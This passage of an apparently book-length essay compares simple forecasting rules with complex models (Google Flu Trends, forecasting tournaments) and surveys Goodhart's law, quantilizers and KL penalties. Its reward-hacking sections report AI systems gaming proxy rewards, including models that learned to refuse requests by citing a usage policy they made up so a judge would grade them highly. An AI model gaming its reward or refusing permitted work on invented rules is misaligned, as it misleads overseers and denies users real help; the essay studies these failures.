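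## Changing conditions: last week's flu figure against Google's model

A long enough history would make the portfolio formula work if markets stayed the same. If conditions change, a longer history may not help, because most of it describes conditions that no longer hold. Premise 3 would gain support if such changes are common where people use capable AI and simple rules perform better than complex models when they occur.

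### Risk, uncertainty and the stable-world principle

Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, distinguish risk from uncertainty. Under risk, as in roulette, a decision-maker knows all the options, their possible consequences and the probability of each. Someone opening a restaurant faces uncertainty because she doesn't know all of these. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, and it resembles Savage's distinction between small worlds and problems like planning a picnic. Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, argues that under uncertainty nobody can assign meaningful probabilities, even subjective ones, because the list of things that might happen is incomplete or keeps changing. Many Bayesians would disagree, and would assign some probability to "something else".

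Gigerenzer uses the distinction to explain where AI does well. Under his stable-world principle, complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data, such as chess and Go. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend doesn't meet these conditions, and he expects a simple algorithm with a few cues to do about as well there as a complex one.

He illustrates the principle with a parent who must decide whether her child should swim in a river or climb trees. Among many hundreds of local children, a dozen have fallen from trees and only one has had an accident in the river. Yesterday, a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. One more accident hardly changes the totals, which still favour the river, but a sensible parent would choose the trees because the river now has a crocodile in it. Gigerenzer takes this as a case where relying on the latest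 event beats Bayesian updating. But it only beats a Bayesian who assumes that the accident rate never changes, since one whose prior included the possibility of crocodiles would also choose the trees.

For unstable problems, Gigerenzer proposes "psychological AI", algorithms built on principles that people use to deal with uncertainty. Herbert Simon had a similar aim when he studied chess masters to make computers play like them. In 1958 he predicted that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years. It took until 1997, and IBM's Deep Blue won mainly by calculating very fast. Gigerenzer thinks Simon chose the wrong kind of problem, because the rules of chess never change.

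### Google Flu Trends and the recency rule

His main example of psychological AI is a flu forecast. Every Friday, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports the percentage of the previous week's doctor visits that were related to flu. In 2008, Google introduced Google Flu Trends, which estimated the current week's percentage from people's searches. The engineers tried 450 million models on 50 million common queries and chose a linear combination of 45 variables. They trained it on data from 2003 to 2007.

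In the model's first test, from 2007 to 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because correlation ignores constant errors. For example, estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

Swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, and the model's estimates were too low for months. The model had learned that flu is common in winter and rare in summer. Google then increased the number of variables to about 160. The new estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than half. Google revised the model twice more and shut it down in 2015. *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, mentions two explanations for the high estimates: news coverage prompted people to search for flu, and the model could not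 separate flu from illnesses with similar symptoms.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google's estimates with the recency rule, which predicts that this week's flu figure will equal last week's. The rule has no adjustable numbers, so it cannot overfit. From March 2007 to August 2015, it missed the true figure by 0.20 percentage points on average, while Google Flu Trends missed by 0.38. The rule was also closer in most weeks in each of the ten regions the CDC monitors.

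A two-parameter linear regression that predicted each week's figure from the previous week's did about as well as the rule. Google's engineers could therefore have matched the rule with a standard statistical method if they had given it the right input.

These results use the CDC's final figures. The CDC revises its reports after publication, so nobody making a forecast on a Friday would have had the final figure for the previous week. Katsikopoulos and his colleagues repeated the comparison with first-release figures, which were missing for some weeks, mostly in summer. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

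| Method | Final figures | First-release figures |
|---|---|---|
| Recency rule | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on last week's figure | about 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |

On first-release figures, the regression had a slightly lower average error than the rule, although its error in the median week was still about 1.2 times the rule's. Its lower average must have come from weeks when the rule missed badly.

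The methods in the city contests all had the same information, but these methods did not. The recency rule started from last week's official figure, whereas Google's original model estimated the current figure from searches. One highly relevant number therefore gave a better forecast than many less relevant ones. This would be a less-is-more effect only if adding the searches to the official figure had made the forecast worse. Katsikopoulos and his colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of Google's error came from bias and how much from variance, because Google kept the algorithm secret.

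### Which customers have stopped buying

Managers who treat a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase also rely on recency. Wübben and von Wangenheim took this rule from an airline and a clothing company and tested it against a Pareto/negative binomial model, which uses how often and how recently a customer has bought to estimate whether she is still active.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that the rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and the model 27%. At the clothing company, the rule misclassified 17% and the model 25%. The two methods tied at an online CD retailer.

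Artinger, Gigerenzer and colleagues later tested this kind of rule on 60 data sets about events that may or may not recur, such as purchases, hospital stays and terrorist attacks. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a 2018 version of this work in which the rule was more accurate than logistic regression and random forests. Gigerenzer has since described the results more modestly, saying recency was as accurate as those methods in 27 retail businesses.

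These are good results for a rule that a shop assistant could apply. They are weaker evidence for the stable-world principle, because the error rates do not show whether customers' habits had changed. The nine-month limit also came from managers with years of experience, while the model had to estimate its parameters from the first half of the data. The rule therefore used some outside information, as tallying does when someone already knows which way each cue points.

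### Simplicity or adaptability

The Oxford econometrician Jennifer Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, accepts that the recency rule beat Google's model but argues that it won because it adapts quickly when the data shift, and that its simplicity did not matter. A constant, such as the long-run average, is one of the simplest possible forecasts, but it is generally useless when the level moves around. In the flu study, Katsikopoulos and his colleagues also tried predicting each week's figure from the same season a year earlier. This rule was about as simple as the recency rule, but its average error was 0.73 percentage points, nearly twice Google's.

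A series with a single jump shows how Castle's argument works. Suppose the weekly flu figure varies randomly around a mean of 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. After ten weeks, a new virus raises the mean to 4%. Consider three forecasters:

- Anna knows the old mean exactly, always predicts 2%, and never notices the jump.
- Ben uses the recency rule.
- Carla also starts by predicting 2%, but she recognizes the jump once she has seen the figure for week 11. From then on, she predicts the average of the figures since the jump.

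In the first ten weeks, Anna's expected squared error is 0.5² = 0.25, the unavoidable noise. Ben's is 0.50, because last week's figure has its own noise, which doubles the variance. Nobody foresees the jump in week 11, so it adds 2² = 4 to everyone's error. From week 12, Ben's error falls back to 0.50 because last week's figure already reflects the new mean, while Anna keeps missing by two points.

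| Forecaster | Weeks 1–10 | Week 11 | Weeks 12–20 | Average over 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (old mean) | 0.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 2.25 |
| Ben (last week's figure) | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Carla (new average after the jump) | 0.25 | 4.25 | 0.50, falling to 0.28 | 0.49 |

Ben easily beat Anna overall, even though she had the best possible model for the first ten weeks. But Carla beat them both with the most complicated method of the three. Her score is a best case, since a real forecaster would miss some jumps and react to some false alarms. If the jump had been smaller than 0.5 points, the standard deviation of the noise, Anna would have remained more accurate than Ben even after it.

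The recency rule does badly when the figure keeps rising or falling. If infections double every week, it always predicts half the true number. Castle therefore warns against using it while an epidemic is growing exponentially. She adds that simple heuristics cannot be used to compare policies. A forecast that repeats last week's figure does not show what would happen if a government closed the schools.

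*Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) presents a second rule, which assumes that the latest change will repeat. If infections rise from 100 to 200, it predicts 300 for the following week. If infections double weekly, the true number would be 400, so this rule predicts three quarters of it, while the first rule predicts half. On the flu data, adding the latest change made little difference. The average error stayed between 0.17 and 0.20 percentage points whether the forecast included all of that change, none of it or any share in between.

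Katsikopoulos and his colleagues also disagreed with Castle about overfitting. She thinks forecasters can control it by keeping only predictors with extremely strong statistical support. With 10,000 useless candidates and a significance level of 0.0001, only one would survive on average. They replied that Google had cut 50 million queries down to 45 and its model had still failed. Both points can be right, because strict selection removes predictors that only seemed to work by accident, but it cannot remove those that really did work and then stopped when conditions changed.

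The reply distinguishes out-of-sample prediction, where the new cases come from the same population as the old ones, from out-of-population prediction, where they come from a different one, such as another region or a later period. In the contest on twenty data sets, a program split each data set at random, so the contest tested only out-of-sample prediction. Take-the-best's success in that contest is therefore not evidence that it copes well with change.

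### From one series to many

In *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor object that the flu comparison covers only one time series, which makes it hard to generalize. Broader evidence is mixed. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a review by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong of 97 comparisons between simple and complex forecasting methods, in which complexity raised the error by 27% on average. They also cite the forecasting competitions run by Spyros Makridakis. In 1979, he had found that simple methods predicted 111 time series better than complex methods did. When critics objected, he invited them to enter their own methods in later contests.

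Both sides cite the fourth of these, M4, which compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. Katsikopoulos and colleagues count it among the contests that confirmed the 1979 result, while Castle points out that a highly complex method won. That method, by Slawek Smyl, combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a simple running average that adapts to new data by giving the most weight to recent values.

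How far ahead one has to predict also matters. Gigerenzer describes a study by Aiken and colleagues that tested a neural network, a random forest and two linear models on flu data. None beat the recency rule one or two weeks ahead, but at three to four weeks the rule lost its advantage and the neural network did best. He also cites a study covering February 2021 to May 2022, when COVID-19 had disrupted the usual pattern of flu. Exponential smoothing was the most accurate method in that study, and no other model consistently beat the recency rule. These results fit his principle fairly well for short-range forecasts.

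Ben Taieb and Taylor suggest training one model on many series at once, as the top M4 entries did. Such a model can be more complex with less risk of overfitting. It might learn from one region how an outbreak typically develops and use that to forecast another region where the disease arrives later.

Pretrained time-series models take this idea much further. Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM 2.5, both released in 2025, are trained on very large collections of series and then forecast a new one from its past values without changing their parameters, much as TabPFN does with tables. If the series jumps, the next week's input includes the new values, so the forecast can adjust. How well it adjusts depends on whether the training data contained similar jumps. The flu comparisons above predate these models, so they don't test whether these models would beat last week's figure.

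### AI in forecasting tournaments

Flu figures come out every week and follow a rough pattern. Questions about politics or business are often about events that happen only once, so they are a harder test of prediction under uncertainty. In an undated interview published by the analytics company Fractal, Gigerenzer said that in uncertain situations there was "no evidence that deep learning and complex models can do any better" than the simple rules people rely on.

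Recent forecasting tournaments provide such evidence. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems predict many kinds of events. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won it for the first time.

In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He is not a neutral observer, because he works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system came third in the spring 2026 Cup. But he also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark, and that in late August AI agents held five of the top ten places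 in the summer Cup.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' deficit in points per question:

| Period | Bots behind professionals by |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
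| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The latest result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot. The result also depended on which bots were on the team, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

These results refute the claim that AI is weak wherever the future is uncertain. They are less direct evidence about whether simple rules are just as good, because the bots competed against people rather than fixed rules. But professional forecasters can use any simple rule they know, including last week's figure, so a system that matches a team of ten professionals is probably at least as accurate as those rules.

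The way these systems work fits Castle's explanation better than the stable-world principle. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a typical system as a language model that a program guides through a long research process. Google's flu model relied only on the search patterns it had learned and could not recognize a new virus. A language model that looks up current information can read about the virus, start from last week's figure and adjust it. It is far more complex than Google's model but far more adaptable.

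Sudden change therefore supports premise 3 only in a narrow range of cases, such as short-range forecasts of a single series by a model that cannot take in new information. The tournaments leave some kinds of uncertainty untested. A single season of questions may not include a shock on the scale of swine flu. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. An example is how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Someone choosing between policies needs such forecasts to compare what would happen under each.

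## Optimizing the wrong target

The portfolio formula and Google's flu model failed because their information was poor or out of date, but their designers had picked sensible goals. AI agents often also maximize a number that is only a stand-in for what people want. More data and computation don't correct a wrong goal, and they can make the results worse by helping the system pursue it. If wrong goals are common where people use capable AI, they support premise 3 better than scarce data or sudden change do, because better systems can partly overcome those two problems.

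### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest score leads to disappointment even when the scores are unbiased. Suppose a company is choosing among ten equally good investments. It estimates the value of each with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The company picks the investment with the highest estimate, which probably has a large positive error. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the largest of ten such errors at 1.54 on average, so the company overrates its choice by that much. With 1,000 investments, the figure is about 3.2.

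Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to be chosen. In a published correction to their figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options. If all three are equal, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the excess falls to 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the excess is 0.07.

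They propose pulling each estimate towards a prior before choosing. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, this lowers the company's expectations without changing its choice. The choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labelled 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest is 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so anyone who trusts the highest label gets five fewer coins than they would have from the box labelled 50.

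The curse makes the winner look better than it is, but it doesn't make searching harmful. Suppose the investments' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variance in the estimates then comes from real differences, so on average half of the winner's lead is real. The best-looking of ten investments has an average estimate of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For the best-looking of 1,000, those figures are 4.6 and 2.3. After the longer search, the company's investment falls further short of its estimate but is worth more.

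### Goodhart's law

A proxy objective is a measurable target that stands in for what people want but can diverge from it. Students' test scores are a reasonable guide to how well a teacher teaches until the school pays teachers by those scores and the teachers start drilling students for the test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) quotes in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

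A small change to the investment example shows how this differs from the optimizer's curse. Suppose one investment in 1,000 has a hidden flaw that makes its true value −10, and the company's measure overrates it enough to score it above every sound investment. The table shows the average true value of the investment with the highest score.

| Options searched | Random errors only | Random errors, plus one flawed option in 1,000 |
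|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | −5.5 |

A search of ten options rarely includes a flawed one. A search of 1,000 includes at least one 63% of the time, and the company then always picks a flawed one. Collecting more data of the same kind would reduce the random errors, but the company would still pick the flawed investments. A prior would help only if it allowed for such flaws.

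Kwa and colleagues prove that, when errors in the scores are unrelated to the true values, the result of a longer search depends on how common enormous errors are. If they are vanishingly rare, options with ever higher scores also have ever higher true values. If they are much more common than enormous true values, the options with the very highest scores are no better on average than one chosen at random.

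### Reward hacking

Engineers run into Goodhart's law when they train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn more reward. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy objective in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, describes a system trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that earned its highest score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, without ever finishing the race. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model learning to name the emotions in a recording padded its answers with emotion words, because the scoring ignored synonyms and rewarded matches, until its developers penalized length.

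No simple program can check qualities such as helpfulness, so developers usually train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its scores as the reward. A 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues found that as a system optimizes against such a reward model, the true quality of its answers first rises and then falls. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in clinical counselling and creative writing, where the reward model's score kept climbing while results on outside benchmarks eventually declined.

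Training against a better judge may only teach a model a subtler way to game it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against two kinds of judge and used a much larger model's grades as the ground truth. Models trained against a judge that scored without reasoning first got high scores from that judge, but their grades from the larger model fell. When the judge reasoned before scoring, the larger model's grades rose too. But the trained models earned those grades by refusing the request, citing a usage policy they had made up, and declaring the refusal appropriate. The larger model graded these answers highly even though the researchers had added a rule against manipulative answers to its instructions. The same trick won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a popular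 benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

These results are the best support so far for premise 3. Imperfect proxies are common where people use capable AI, and a system that searches less thoroughly can do better. The results show that limiting optimization can help, but not that a simple rule does better. One way to limit optimization is to keep a system close to what people would ordinarily do.

### Quantilizers

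In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits how strongly it optimizes. It starts with a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy objective and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by its original probability. In that example, the agent imitates people when q = 1, and as q approaches zero it gets closer to always choosing the highest-ranked action a person might take.

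The attraction is a limit on harm. Let D(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and let h(a) be the harm from that action which the proxy misses, where h(a) is never negative. The quantilizer discards the actions outside the top fraction. To make the remaining probabilities add up to one, it divides them by q. (An action on the boundary may keep only part of its weight.) The quantilizer's probability Q(a) therefore satisfies:

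Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary human action

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times the human level. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, and the plan that ranks first on the proxy would cause a $10 million disaster. The person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking that plan, so the expected loss is $1,000. The quantilizer picks at random from the top 100 plans, so its expected loss is $100,000, exactly at the limit. A maximizer always picks the top plan and loses $10 million. The quantilizer's limit holds even if nobody knows which plan is the disaster.

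A smaller q isn't always better. In the example with flawed investments, a quantilizer averages a true value of 1.1 with q = 0.1 but 0.7 with q = 0.01. A random pick averages about zero, and a maximizer that considers every option averages −10. The best q depends on how much hidden harm the base distribution contains, which the designer usually doesn't know.

Generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score has a similar limit. An answer can win only if it is among the N, so its probability is at most N times what it would be if only one answer were generated. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this method can still lead to reward hacking when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers. A limit of 1,000 times the usual harm is weak protection, as the bottom row of the table shows.

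Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected score on the proxy. *When to use quantilization* explains why an obvious alternative has no such limit. An agent could add a bonus to each action's score for being common among people, then take the action with the highest total. It would take that same action every time, so if people take it one time in a million, the agent multiplies its hidden harm by a million.

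The limit depends on the proxy missing only harms. Suppose a few human actions do enormous unmeasured good and a few do enormous unmeasured damage, so the two cancel out on average. A quantilizer might discard the good ones and keep the damaging ones. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only pure imitation guarantees a minimum level of performance.

He also tested quantilizers on three simple tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. The ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from the higher-scoring part of a set of human demonstrations, outperformed the reinforcement learners on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, and only with the strictest setting. On the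 other two, including the only one where the theory provided a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

There is no established way to turn a large language model into a quantilizer. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, someone who helped write a related proposal for risk-averse AI calls this an open problem.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers of language models more often use a penalty. A policy is a system's rule for choosing actions, and the reference policy is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, when it had learned mainly to imitate text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective, which training maximizes:

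average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over the new policy's outputs, where p is an output's probability under the new policy and q is its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a model always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in 1,000 times, its divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. β sets the penalty per nat.

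The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward/β)

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show that modestly weakening the penalty can turn a rare fault into the model's normal behaviour. Suppose 0.1% of the reference model's outputs are bad, but the reward model scores them one point higher than the good ones. The trained model then gives a bad output 0.7% of the time with β = 0.5, 13% of the time with β = 0.2, and 96% of the time with β = 0.1.

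Checking the reward model beforehand may not reveal the fault. If experts review 100 outputs from the reference model, there is a 90% chance that none is bad. Dandapanthula and colleagues chose outputs to label that were more likely to matter after training. In tests on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the reward model with these labels reduced reward hacking, while labels on ordinary outputs did not. More data can therefore help correct a wrong target if the data show where the target is wrong.

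Kwa and colleagues found a further weakness when the reward model makes enormous errors. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000 adds less than 0.0005 nats of KL divergence. If the reward model overrates that output by a million points, the average reward rises by about 99 points, although the language model's answers have hardly changed. Capping the reward prevents this. The two open reward models they tested did not seem prone to such extreme errors.

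### The silent teacher

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) questions whether staying close to the reference model keeps a system close to people. The reference model is only a prediction of what people would do. Suppose people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000 because it was trained on too little data to rule the action out. A system that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from people.

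Their argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator and goes as follows:

1. In a new kind of situation, the imitator has to allow for actions that people would never take.
2. It should be especially slow to rule out behaviour that is simple to describe.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple to describe, for example "do whatever maximizes the reward".
4. An agent can therefore wait for something unprecedented to happen and then switch to such a policy at a small cost in divergence.

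The penalty depends on how long a description is needed to specify the reward, the triggering event and a few other quantities, not on how long the agent keeps up the new behaviour. More human data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number falls extraordinarily slowly.

The researchers looked for the same effect in a real language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, an open language model, served as both the student and the reference policy. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They capped the divergence for the whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats rather than penalizing it.

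With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half of the maximum reward. Short turns also left room for more replies. Silence used much of the budget at first because Mixtral gave it a low probability, but after a few silent turns that probability rose, and staying silent used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly its whole budget to move towards the same behaviour and partly succeeded. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons.

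If an agent always does something that the model does in one conversation in 22,000, its divergence from the model is about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues think an even smaller share of real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the agent had stayed closer to the model than to people. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the divergence per word was lower but empty replies were at least as frequent, so a low average per word gives little assurance.

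The harm in this experiment was mild, and the theory describes an imitator that nobody can build. The agent's silence was simple and earned a high reward, which supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviours the reference model fails to rule out. The experiment did not test whether the best policies are simple in general.

They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator would consider several plausible models of the human and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Those probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the agent would ask for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the human is among those considered, this keeps the agent at least as close to human behavior as comparing it directly with people would. But the method needs people on call, and Cohen and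 colleagues know of no practical way to compute it for a large model.

Developers have partly moved away from the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that it slows training, and that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards. Liu and colleagues also left it out by default because it hadn't improved their results. Ackermann's group argues that hacks often occur where a slight change in the answer changes the reward a lot. Their alternative steers training towards regions where the reward changes less, and it did better than the penalty across their experiments without holding the model close to its starting point. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) keeps a reference policy but compares the situations that the trained and reference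 policies lead to, instead of their individual actions. This gave better true performance in all the environments tested.

### The reference policy as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the formula for the new probabilities has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward in place of the evidence. With a very large β, the policy stays close to the reference whatever the rewards are, much as an infinitely strong prior turns regression into tallying.

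The shop manager should trust her data more as deliveries accumulate, but a reward model with a systematic flaw does not become more accurate the longer a system optimizes against it. Extra computation is therefore no reason to weaken the penalty.

Penalizing a model for moving away from its reference policy can also make it worse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied training in which the checker accepted some hacks as well as correct answers. In one setting, training with little or no penalty made hacks rarer. A stronger penalty pulled the model back towards its original mix of hacks and correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the original mix is better than the one training would reach without it.

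### Human-like actions and legible plans

None of these methods requires anyone to understand how the system chooses. Human behaviour can itself be hard to explain, as the outfielders' is. A quantilizer could rank human-like actions with a neural network that nobody can follow, and the limit on harm would still hold. The evidence here therefore supports premise 3 but does not show that legibility is the remedy.

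People can also understand a strategy that doesn't resemble human behaviour. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) increased a model's reward by rewriting its instructions instead of changing its parameters. The new instructions described the reward hacks in plain language. Deleting those passages improved the model's behaviour and preserved its legitimate gains.

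Staying close to human behavior offers little protection against harms that people commonly cause. If one action in 1,000 in the base distribution is fraudulent, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may commit fraud up to 10% of the time. The protection also weakens when an agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With q = 0.1, each step can be up to ten times as likely as it would be for a person, so a harmful sequence of six steps can be up to a million times as likely. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

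Quantilizing whole plans would avoid this multiplication, but it requires a good model of which long plans people would carry out, and human data contain far more examples of single steps than of long plans. An agent told to cut costs at a chemical plant might postpone an inspection one month and leave a safety post vacant the next. Managers often do either, so no step would look unusual when checked on its own, even if a long series of such savings made the plant dangerous.

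## What legibility is, and whether legible models are less accurate

Premise 4 holds that requiring legibility preserves the advantage of simple rules. That depends on what the requirement asks for. Arguments from heuristics to AI policy tend to run together five properties:

- a short description, such as a rule that fits on an index card
- human origin, meaning that a person devised the strategy
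- resemblance to human behaviour
- a process that people can follow, which is what makes a strategy legible
- a checkable answer, which someone can verify without understanding how it was found

Take-the-best arguably has all five when it compares city sizes, since anyone can look up the populations afterwards. Most strategies have only some of them.

### Tallies, regressions and unread proofs

Suppose a judge detains any defendant who meets at least two of three conditions: he is under 25, he has missed a court date before, and he has earlier convictions. This rule is short and easy to follow, whether she invented it or a program found it. But not all of its answers can be checked, because if she detains a man, nobody will learn whether he would have come to court.

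Linear regression also has a short description, a list of weights to multiply and add, but even trained people misunderstand it. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a study by Emre Soyer and Robin Hogarth in which economists misinterpreted regression weights, and one by Lee Green and David Mehr in which doctors rejected such models because they did not understand them. Weights are easy to misread because each one gives the change in the prediction when one cue changes and the others stay fixed. For example, a regression of house prices on floor area and number of bedrooms may give bedrooms a negative weight, because among houses of equal area, those with more bedrooms have smaller rooms. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that houses with many bedrooms generally sell for less.

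Suppose a program writes a proof a million lines long, and a proof checker confirms that every line follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. The proof as a whole is not legible, but a mathematician can rely on the theorem without reading the proof. She only has to make sure that the program proved the statement she cares about, which the checker cannot do for her.

Some answers can be checked without a proof or any knowledge of how they were found. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write programs and repeatedly revise the ones that score best, found a way to place 593 equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions so that all of them touch it and none overlap. The previous record was 592. A computer can verify the arrangement by calculating about 176,000 distances between pairs of spheres.

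### A short rule found by machine search

AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs some processor capacity and some memory. If a machine runs out of one while it still has plenty of the other, the leftover capacity is stranded. *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper on the system, prints the whole rule, which takes seven lines of code. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. Then:

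score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Google's scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines with more room. The last two are smallest when c and m are equal, so they favour machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. The table shows the scores for a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory.

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
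|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 64 GB | 0.50 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| C | 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

The job goes to machine C. Machine B ranks last because two such jobs would take all its processors and leave 48 GB of its memory unusable.

A competent engineer can follow this rule well enough to find mistakes in it, such as a division by zero when a job needs no memory. But she can't tell from the code that this formula suits Google's workloads better than similar ones. The evidence for that came from simulations on past workloads, a test on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measurements after Google adopted the rule.

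Those measurements showed that the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the rule had been in use for over a year. According to the white paper, the engineers chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The 0.7% is the gain over Google's previous rule, so it doesn't measure the advantage over reinforcement learning. The risk was limited because the scheduler applies the rule only to machines it has already found able to run the job.

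The table shows how the cases differ.

| Case | Short | Human origin | Resembles human behaviour | People can follow it | Checkable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's three-cue tally | Yes | Either | Possibly | Yes | Only if she releases him |
| Regression | Fairly | Weights come from a program | No | Often not | Depends on the task |
| Million-line proof | No | No | No | Only line by line | Yes |
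| Scheduling rule | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Overall savings only |

The scheduling rule's origin is mixed because AlphaEvolve started from the one already in use.

A model designed by people isn't necessarily legible. Experts used surveys, not machine learning, to build COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. Its documentation suggests that people could follow it, but its owner keeps the details secret, so defendants and judges can't.

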